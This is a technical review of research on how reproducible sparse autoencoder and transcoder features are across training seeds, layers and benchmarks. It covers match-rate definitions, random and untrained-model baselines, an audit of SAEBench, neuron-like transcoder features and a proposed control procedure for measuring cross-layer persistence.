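Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights. In their most often cited result, SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, according to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026). Under the strict definition used, a feature is shared only if one-to-one matching on encoder directions and one-to-one matching on decoder directions both pair it with the same feature in the other SAE, and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7.

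Song and colleagues use a different score, the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions under the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi} \sum_i \frac{|d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}|}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_{\pi(i)}\|} .$$

The reported score for TopK SAEs on a language model's activations is about 0.80. This is the average similarity of the paired features, not the share of features that match. If three quarters of the pairs have a similarity of 1 and the rest have 0.2, the score is 0.80 and 75% of the pairs pass a threshold of 0.7. If half have 0.95 and half have 0.65, the score is still 0.80, but only 50% pass. The score also ignores signs, so two features that write opposite vectors count as a perfect match.

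Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, instead measure how reliably each individual feature comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. A feature's reappearance probability is the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contain a feature with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 0.75. That average is the nearest-neighbour match rate between two dictionaries for the same layer, which makes it easy to compare with a cross-layer match rate. Roughly half of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 8% to 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. (One table puts the stable share at 52% and another at 45% for what seems to be the same setting.)

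Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs at each of several sparsity levels on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. They counted a feature as stable if it had a decoder match of at least 0.7 in both other runs. The share of stable features was 64% with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. Most features in that last dictionary were dead, but even among the live ones, only about 16% were stable.

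These figures may overstate how consistent the dictionaries are across runs, because both teams gave every run its training data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that the shared order probably makes the dictionaries easier to match.

It is less clear which type of SAE is most reproducible. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features were stable in a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE at similar sparsity, though the L1 SAE explained less of the variance (83% versus 89%). When both explained 90% of the variance, 60% of JumpReLU features were stable, compared with 50% of TopK features. But in an artificial test by Song and colleagues, TopK recovered the true directions much better than a standard SAE (average similarity of 0.97 versus 0.63). In that test, the TopK SAE had the correct number of features and the correct $k$, which nobody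 knows for a language model. The L1 penalty may help on real data because it can break ties between equally sparse descriptions.

### Training data and weight penalties

The amount of training data affects features more than it affects reconstruction. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with SAEs trained on 500 million. As the data increased from 5 to 25 to 50 million vectors, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict definition rose from 2.2% to 16.9% to 28.9% for BatchTopK SAEs, and from 28.4% to 41.1% to 47.3% for ReLU SAEs. Inserting the SAEs trained on less data into the model raised its next-token loss only slightly more than inserting the full-data SAEs did. More data did not consistently reduce absorption.

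Two details make these percentages hard to interpret. The paper keeps the number of training steps fixed but also uses each vector only once, which seems contradictory, so the smaller runs may have been shorter as well. The runs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were unrelated. If the runs did share starting weights, changing the seed as well as the data would probably lower the agreement.

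Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to make SAEs more reproducible by adding a penalty on the squared size of their weights. In TopK SAEs for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the share of live features that were strictly shared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty killed most features. With 40 active features per token, only 1,699 of 16,384 stayed alive, so the number of shared features rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would learn much the same features, but they leave that comparison to future work.

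Without the penalty, Jedryszek and Crook also found much less agreement between runs than Lim and colleagues, who used TopK SAEs on the same layer of the same model. Fewer than 10% of their features had a decoder match above 0.7, compared with 64% for Lim and colleagues. The definitions can't explain this gap, because Lim and colleagues used the stricter one, which required a match in both other runs. The dictionaries differed in width (16,384 and 8,192 features) and probably in other training details. A published agreement figure is therefore a poor guide to how reproducible another team's dictionaries are, even for the same model and layer.

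### Whether matched features have the same effect

Two features can have similar directions but affect the model differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested this in the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, matched features one to one by their decoder directions, and removed each feature and its match separately. A pair passed if the difference between the two resulting changes in the model's output was at most half the size of the change from removing the first feature.

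| Setting | Both cosine similarities above 0.7 | Same effect when removed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 79% | 70% |

Only pairs with both similarities above 0.7 passed, but many such pairs failed, including 208 of 512 at layer 6 of DINOv2. The reason is visible in the difference between what two features add at the layer itself. Relative to the size of the first feature's contribution, the squared difference is

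$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the activations over all tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall sizes. If $c = 0.95$, $\rho = 0.8$ and $r = 1$, the squared difference is 0.48, well above Li's limit of 0.25. A rule with this limit predicted whether a pair would pass with at most 1.3% errors on the first set of test images, without running the rest of the model.

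Li also tested whether several features together could replace one that had no good match. Even a weighted sum of all features in the other dictionary passed this test for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 poorly matched pairs in each setting. If splitting were the main reason for missing matches, such sums should have worked more often. The result may not carry over to language models, and Li's dictionaries at layer 6 were unusually dense, with 552 features active on each token.

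The main agreement figures thus measure different things:

| Study | Compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | seeds, Llama 3 8B | share paired by both encoder and decoder matching, both similarities above 0.7 | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | seeds, TopK SAEs on a language model | average absolute decoder similarity of one-to-one pairs | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 96 seeds, GPT-2 | average share of other runs with a decoder match of at least 0.7 | 75% |
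| Lim and colleagues | three seeds, Pythia-70M | share with a decoder match of at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 and 500 million vectors, Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | as Paulo and Belrose | 29% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | three seeds, Pythia-70M | as Paulo and Belrose, live features only | under 2%, or 35% with a weight penalty |
| Li | five seeds, image models | share of pairs with nearly the same effect when removed | 12% to 70% |

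### Which features come back

Unstable features tend to matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features and random sets of unstable ones. They made the unstable sets four times as large because unstable features activate less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. A match rate that counts every feature equally therefore gives a lot of weight to features that contribute little. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

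Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features together occupy fewer dimensions than an equal number of stable features, and that the main directions of this region are similar in every run, so unstable features aren't just noise. They suggest that different runs cover the same region with different sets of features, as with the three rotated features in a plane. To check that this can happen, they generated data in 32 dimensions from 80 unrestricted directions and 20 that lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the features for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of about 0.25.

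The evidence for this explanation is weaker in GPT-2. The shared region has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, so two dictionaries can share it and still have little else in common. Gerasimov and colleagues note that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

Lim and colleagues tested how well statistics from a single dictionary predict which features are stable. The best predictor was neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours. On its own, it distinguished stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 82%, compared with 61% for how often a feature activates. Combining six such statistics raised the AUROC to 87%.

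They found that crowded features were more stable, although they had expected the opposite because a crowded region should offer more alternative arrangements. Matched features also activated on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, and this agreement was strongest in the most crowded regions. This is evidence against the worry that crowded features match more often only because they have more chances of finding a similar direction in the other dictionary. The greater stability of crowded features is hard to reconcile with the idea that unstable features are competing descriptions of a shared region. It doesn't directly contradict the result on that region's dimension, however, because crowding concerns a feature's ten closest neighbours and the dimension concerns all unstable features together.

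Such a predictor would help researchers with only one dictionary per layer, because it could flag unmatched features that would probably not reappear in a second dictionary trained at the same layer either. Lim and colleagues trained theirs on Pythia-70M, and it transferred to GPT-2 small with an AUROC of 77% after they rescaled the statistics. They tested it only on TopK SAEs, whereas both *Gemma Scope* suites use JumpReLU.

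With enough computing power, researchers can also build more reproducible dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

### Same-layer agreement as a reference

Suppose two dictionaries for the same layer match on 30% of their features, and dictionaries for adjacent layers match on 25% under the same rule. Of the 75% of features that don't match across layers, a change in the model might explain only 5 percentage points, because about 70% would fail to match even if the model had changed nothing.

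We also can't divide 25 by 30 and conclude that 83% of the content persisted. Suppose that 30 of 100 features always come back in a new dictionary if their content is there, and the other 70 never do. If 25 features match, then the content of those 25 persisted and the content of the remaining 5 of the 30 didn't, but we can't tell whether the content of the other 70 did. The share of features whose content persisted could be anywhere from 25%, if none of the 70 persisted, to 95%, if all of them did.

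More generally, let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ has a match in a second dictionary for the same layer, and let $s_i$ be 1 if its content persists to the next layer and 0 otherwise. If persistent features are as easy to match at the next layer as at their own, the ratio of the two match rates is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\, s_i}{\sum_i p_i},$$

an average that gives the most weight to the most reproducible features. It equals the share of features that persist only if persistence is unrelated to reproducibility. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features in GPT-2 are much more likely than unstable ones to have a match at the next layer. Their content may really persist more often, or they may just be easier to match, and the ratio can't distinguish these explanations.

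The reference can also differ between the two layers. In GPT-2, the share of stable features rose from 34% at layer 4 to 48% at layer 10, and the share of unstable ones fell from 22% to 3%. Cross-layer match rates could therefore rise with depth even if the model changed its content equally at every layer. Balcells and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-2 small, with the most turnover in the later layers, so this kind of trend in seed dependence is unlikely to explain their result.

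Shared starting weights may also inflate the match rate between layers. If a suite uses the same seed at every layer, neighbouring dictionaries start with the same directions and may end up with similar features partly for that reason. The match rate between layers could even exceed the match rate between different seeds at one layer.

A sound comparison across layers needs dictionaries trained from at least two seeds at each layer, with the same width, L0, training data and matching rule. Researchers can then report the match rate between seeds at the earlier layer, the same rate at the later layer, and the average match rate across layers for pairs with different seeds. Some matches arise by chance, so researchers should also report results for random dictionaries.

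It also helps to report cross-layer matches separately for features that reappear in a second dictionary trained on the same layer and features that don't. Suppose 300 of 1,000 features reappear, and 250 of the 1,000 have a match at the next layer, but only 180 of those 250 are among the 300. Then 60% of the reproducible features have a match at the next layer. Dividing 250 by 300 would give 83%, because it includes 70 matches for features that didn't reappear. Those 70 matches need checking, since it is odd for a feature to have a counterpart in a different layer but not in a second dictionary for its own layer.

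Few published cross-layer results include such a reference. For example, the high turnover that Balcells and colleagues found in GPT-2 small depends on their threshold of 0.95. In the Pythia-70M dictionaries that Lim and colleagues trained, the median correlation between stable features and their matches at the same layer was only 0.90, so over half of even these features would have fallen below that threshold. The models and dictionaries differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but much of the apparent turnover in GPT-2 small could come from the dictionaries. The extra seeds that McDougall and colleagues released for the Gemma 3 models make such a check possible.

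## Chance levels and control measurements

The match rate between two dictionaries trained on the same layer gives a realistic upper limit for the match rate between layers. Researchers also need a lower reference, the score that meaningless features would get. Tests of single-layer dictionaries suggest that this score can be surprisingly high.

### Good reconstruction with few true features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with 3,200 known directions, in which two common types of SAE explained two thirds of the variance but found almost none of them. All directions were equally common in that version. In a second version, closer to real dictionaries, the probability that a direction is active ranges from about 1 in 316,000 to 1 in 16.

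In this second version, four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features and the correct L0 of 20, explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9%, and almost all the directions they recovered were among the most common. Matryoshka SAEs train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own.

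The contrast between 71% and 7–9% depends partly on how one counts. Under the stated distribution, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activations, so an SAE that finds only those directions has found about half of what is active in a typical example. This can't explain the result in the first version, where all directions were equally common. Because SAEs are least likely to get rare features right, it does suggest reporting the match rate between layers both with every feature counted equally and with each feature weighted by how often it is active.

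### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compare ordinary SAEs with three kinds that can't learn freely:

- In a Frozen Decoder SAE, the decoder directions are random and never change, while the encoder trains normally.
- In a Frozen Encoder SAE, the encoder directions are random and never change, while the activation thresholds and the decoder train normally.
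- In a Soft-Frozen Decoder SAE, the decoder directions start at random and can move, but only while their cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.

All of these were trained on the same 500 million tokens. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how accurately the best one or five features classify texts, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing replaces the feature activations for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit should change the model's answer about the city's country but not its answer about the language spoken there, and the score averages success on both.

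| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 on interpretability and the best baseline scored 0.87, judged by how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from its description.

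According to the paper's summary, the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The Frozen Decoder comes close on probing (0.69 against 0.72), and the Soft-Frozen Decoder on editing (0.73 against 0.72). Across three layers in two models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-feature probing and 20 of 30 for editing. They do learn something useful, but much less of their score depends on it than one might expect.

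The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas the nearest of 73,728 random directions in this model would typically reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a given true direction lies within any feature's permitted range is below $10^{-315}$, but a feature can be useful without pointing that closely at a concept. Their stricter test is harder to dismiss, because editing still scored 0.68 when they raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of at most 0.31.

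Freezing the decoder is a limited control for probing and descriptions, because both depend on when a feature activates. The encoder determines this, and it is still trained in two of the three baselines. The Frozen Encoder baseline is the stricter test for these measures, and about 30% of its features still had an interpretability score above 0.7.

The editing score's chance level should be about 0.5, because an edit that changes nothing preserves the language but fails to change the country. One Frozen Decoder SAE for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance but scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the ordinary SAE. Nearly equal scores on that model mainly show that the test can't distinguish the dictionaries.

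### SAEs on untrained transformers

Another control trains the SAE on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap, Lawson, Farnik and Aitchison, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, as showing that SAEs find features even in these models.

A transformer with random weights still has structured activations, because its input is ordinary text, every token has its own starting vector, and every layer adds to the residual stream. An SAE could therefore find a feature for "Paris" at every layer of an untrained model, and those features could match from one layer to the next. If a trained model had the same match rate, the matches would be weak evidence that it had learned to preserve anything.

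If the untrained model's layers add very little to the residual stream, activations at neighbouring layers will be nearly identical, and the match rate will be too high for a fair comparison. Rescaling each layer's output to the relative size it has in the trained model would reduce this problem.

### An audit of the benchmarks

A benchmark can also fail simple checks that don't involve random baselines. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six benchmarks from SAEBench, the suite that also supplied the probing and editing tests for the random baselines. Chanin first runs each benchmark five times on one published SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, changing only the evaluation's random seed. Chanin then uses the spread across the five runs to compute the smallest difference between two single runs that would be reliable at the 95% level.

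| Benchmark | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Probing, five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Interpretability of descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing, one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |

The gap of 0.03 between the Frozen Decoder and the ordinary SAE in one-feature probing is smaller than the 0.035 needed here, so a single run of each wouldn't reliably separate a trained decoder from a random one. (Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise.)

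The last two benchmarks did worst. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features most closely linked to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms only the classifier for that class. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the gender features are removed. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens, as if training made the SAEs worse. On artificial data with known directions, spurious correlation removal was negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality when many features were removed. Chanin advises against using either benchmark.

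Most of the benchmarks also failed to distinguish similar SAEs. In a comparison of four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each trained with three random seeds, only seven of 34 scores varied more between variants than chance could explain, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The average correlation between the benchmarks' rankings was 0.44 when the SAEs were very different, but 0.08 for the similar SAEs.

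None of these scores measures coherence between layers, but the same checks would work for a score that does. Researchers can repeat the measurement on a new sample of text and track it during training. Tracking it during training matters if dictionaries at different layers start with the same weights, because their match rate is then 100% before any training.

Some of this false agreement can survive training. Korznikov and colleagues found that a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end, while most decoder directions had barely moved. If two features at different layers each keep a cosine similarity of 0.85 with a shared starting direction, and have nothing else in common, their similarity to each other is 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.7.

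### Transcoder features that copy neurons

A transcoder's features could also look meaningful because they copy neurons already in the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* looks for such copies in 13 open transcoders by comparing each feature with those neurons.

The comparison requires an encoder direction for each neuron, which is less obvious in a gated MLP block. A gated neuron's activation is $\sigma(g)\,u$, where $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$ are two projections of the input and $\sigma$ is a smooth version of ReLU. Strong activations mostly occur when $g$ is large and positive, so $\sigma(g) \approx g$ and the activation is roughly $g\,u$. The input direction that changes it fastest is then

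$$u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}} .$$

If $u$ and $g$ are about the same size, this vector points along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ for positive $u$ and along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ for negative $u$. The paper therefore treats each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation.

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder directions both have a high cosine similarity with those of the same neuron. The paper uses a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Both thresholds are far above chance. In Gemma 3 4B, the nearest of 20,480 random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.08.

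The table gives the percentage of neuron features at a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the first and second half of each model's layers. The bottom two rows are for cross-layer transcoders.

| Model | Share of dictionary, early / late (%) | Share of active features, early / late (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.1 / 3.6 | 27 / 48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.6 / 7.2 | 22 / 53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.5 / 10.7 | 12 / 43 |
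| Gemma 3 27B | 3.9 / 17.7 | 22 / 55 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8 / 3.8 | 26 / 14 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 6.5 / 9.4 | 46 / 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, narrow dictionary | 25.9 / 31.1 | 24 / 34 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 23.9 / 21.7 | 43 / 35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.4 / 7.2 | 10 / 25 |

Neuron features are a minority of every dictionary, but in the later layers of several models they make up about half of the features active on a token. Their share of activations increases with depth in those models but decreases in Qwen 3 1.7B and the Gemma 2 2B cross-layer transcoder. With the looser threshold of 0.6, at a layer two thirds of the way through the model, the share rises from 57.9% in Gemma 3 1B to 82.8% in Gemma 3 27B.

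A neuron feature isn't an exact copy of its neuron. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature is active about a third as often as its neuron, even when a neuron counts as active only if it is among the 32 strongest on a token. The transcoder seems to keep only some of the neuron's uses.

Neuron features also reappear in other training runs. Two TopK transcoders with 32,000 features each, trained from different seeds, shared about 9,800 features, of which 7,600 were neuron features. With a million features each, they shared 22,000, little more than twice as many, and 10,500 of those were neuron features.

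The paper's JumpReLU results contradict its claim that only neuron features recur across seeds. At a width of 262,000, about 67,000 JumpReLU features recurred, while only about 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurred without resembling any single neuron. The paper acknowledges this group but doesn't explain it. Since the *Gemma Scope 2* transcoders use JumpReLU, it would be a mistake to dismiss all their non-neuron features as accidents of training.

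For cross-layer transcoders, the paper measures how much of a feature's output goes to later layers. If feature $i$ reads at layer $s$ and has the decoder direction $d_i^{\,s \to \ell}$ for layer $\ell$, its cross-layer decoder ratio is

$$\text{CLDR}_i = \frac{\sum_{\ell > s} \|d_i^{\,s \to \ell}\|^2}{\sum_{\ell \ge s} \|d_i^{\,s \to \ell}\|^2}.$$

Features unlike any neuron generally have a ratio above 0.8, while the neuron-like features in late layers cluster around 0.5. These values also need a baseline that depends on the layer, because early features have more later layers to write to. In the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, a feature that writes equally to every layer it can reach has a ratio of 0.96 at the first layer and 0.88 at layer 18 (counting from zero). A ratio of 0.8 is below both values, so it doesn't by itself show an unusual preference for later layers.

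### What single neurons leave unexplained

Probing gives little reason to prefer transcoder features to neurons. On the 113 classification tasks that Chanin's most reliable benchmark uses, the best single neuron's average AUROC was 1 to 7 percentage points higher than the best single transcoder feature's in all eight models tested.

Transcoders do better on a different test. The researchers trained probes to detect 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". Probes on Gemma 3 4B's neurons reached an average AUROC of 98.8%, but the text that most strongly activated each selected neuron almost never contained the pair. For transcoder features, it did in 75.6% of cases. A probe can therefore be nearly perfect even if the unit it reads mainly responds to something else.

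This advantage depends on how the transcoder was trained. On Qwen 3 4B, the features of a Matryoshka transcoder passed the same check for 21.7% of the pairs, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder.

Other features combine several neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons are active at layer 22. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "teddy". A TopK transcoder has features whose strongest examples contain only "red". The decoder direction of one such feature has a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the closest neuron and 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons. This is a single prompt, but it plausibly shows a transcoder separating meanings that the neurons mix.

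### Similarity that features inherit

A simplified calculation shows how much similarity features could inherit from the content that neighbouring layers share. Suppose each layer adds a vector that is perpendicular to the residual stream and $r$ times as long. The cosine similarity between the stream before and after $k$ layers is then

$$(1 + r^2)^{-k/2} .$$

With $r = 0.3$, this is 0.96 after one layer and still 0.65 after ten.

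We can treat a random direction as a feature that is active on the 1% of tokens with the highest dot product. If the dot products are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.96 between the layers, the feature is active at the second layer on about 70% of the tokens where it was active at the first, compared with 1% for two unrelated features. A direction with no meaning could therefore have a necessity and sufficiency of 0.7 and be active at both layers about seventy times as often as expected by chance. Kendiukhov required only eight times the rate expected by chance for a link between layers in Geneformer, although those layers were five or six apart.

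Strict correlation thresholds offer some protection. Balcells and colleagues used a threshold of 0.95, which would probably exclude this feature because its on–off patterns at the two layers correlate at only about 0.7.

Matching by direction has a different chance level, which depends on how the directions are distributed. For 16,384 uniformly random directions in 768 dimensions, the nearest neighbour of any given direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.14, far below a threshold of 0.7. If the directions all lay within the same 20 dimensions, that similarity would typically be about 0.75. Dictionary directions aren't uniformly random, so the random directions they are compared with need to follow the shape of the model's activity. For some of their baselines, Korznikov and colleagues drew directions with the same covariance (the pattern of which dimensions vary together, and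 how much) as real activations. This raised the Frozen Decoder's explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57.

### A control procedure

The following steps apply these controls together to a match rate between layers 10 and 11. None of the papers discussed here tests the whole procedure, and the first two steps rest on the reasoning above, not on published findings about coherence.

1. Measure the similarity of the dense activations. Subtract each layer's average vector and compute the cosine similarity between the two layers at every token. Then apply the layer-10 dictionary to layer-11 activations. If it explains almost as much variance there as the layer-11 dictionary does, the matches may only show that the layers share most of their content.

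2. Shuffle the pairs. For activation measures, move one layer's activations by whole documents so that the tokens no longer correspond, and repeat the entire search for partners. This exposes matches that arise from having many candidates. Suppose every feature is active on 10 of a million tokens. Any two will overlap somewhere with a probability of only about 1 in 10,000, but with 24,576 candidates, each feature will have two or three such partners by chance. For directions, pairing features at random reveals a component that most of the dictionary shares.

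3. Use random dictionaries. Train frozen baselines at both layers with the same width and L0, and with random directions that follow each layer's covariance. Independent random directions at the two layers give a chance level for direction matching. Using the same random directions at both layers makes every direction match by construction, so the correlation of their activations shows how much persistence an arbitrary direction has.

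4. Repeat the measurement on an untrained model with the same architecture and text. This exposes matches that come from token identity and from the way layers add to the residual stream.

5. Train a second seed at each layer. Without it, differences between training runs can look like changes in the model, and shared starting weights can look like persistence.

6. Compare with the neuron basis. For transcoders, compute the same statistics for neurons, using the direction each neuron writes and the encoder directions of neurons in the next layer. If these links are equally strong and concentrated, the dictionary isn't needed to find them. Reporting neuron features separately also shows whether the result depends on them.

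7. Intervene in a way that training didn't optimise. Remove a layer-10 feature and check whether its layer-11 partner changes by more than the direct path through the residual stream predicts. Compare the effect with that of removing unrelated features that are active about as often and as strongly. This exposes pairs that only occur together, as well as scores that are high partly because training optimised them, like the correspondence statistics in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. A feature that the layer only passes on should show no effect beyond the direct path, so a null result here doesn't rule out persistence.

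Suppose 45% of layer-10 features have a match at layer 11. The rate is 1% after shuffling, 20% for random dictionaries, 30% in an untrained model and 55% between two layer-10 dictionaries trained with different seeds. The matches are therefore not coincidences, and the rate is close to that for two dictionaries of the same layer. But the untrained model reaches two thirds of the trained model's rate. The 15-point difference between them does not measure the share of features whose persistence the model learned, because different features may match in the trained model. Estimating that share would require checking how many of the matched features respond to single tokens regardless of context, since an untrained model could produce those as well.
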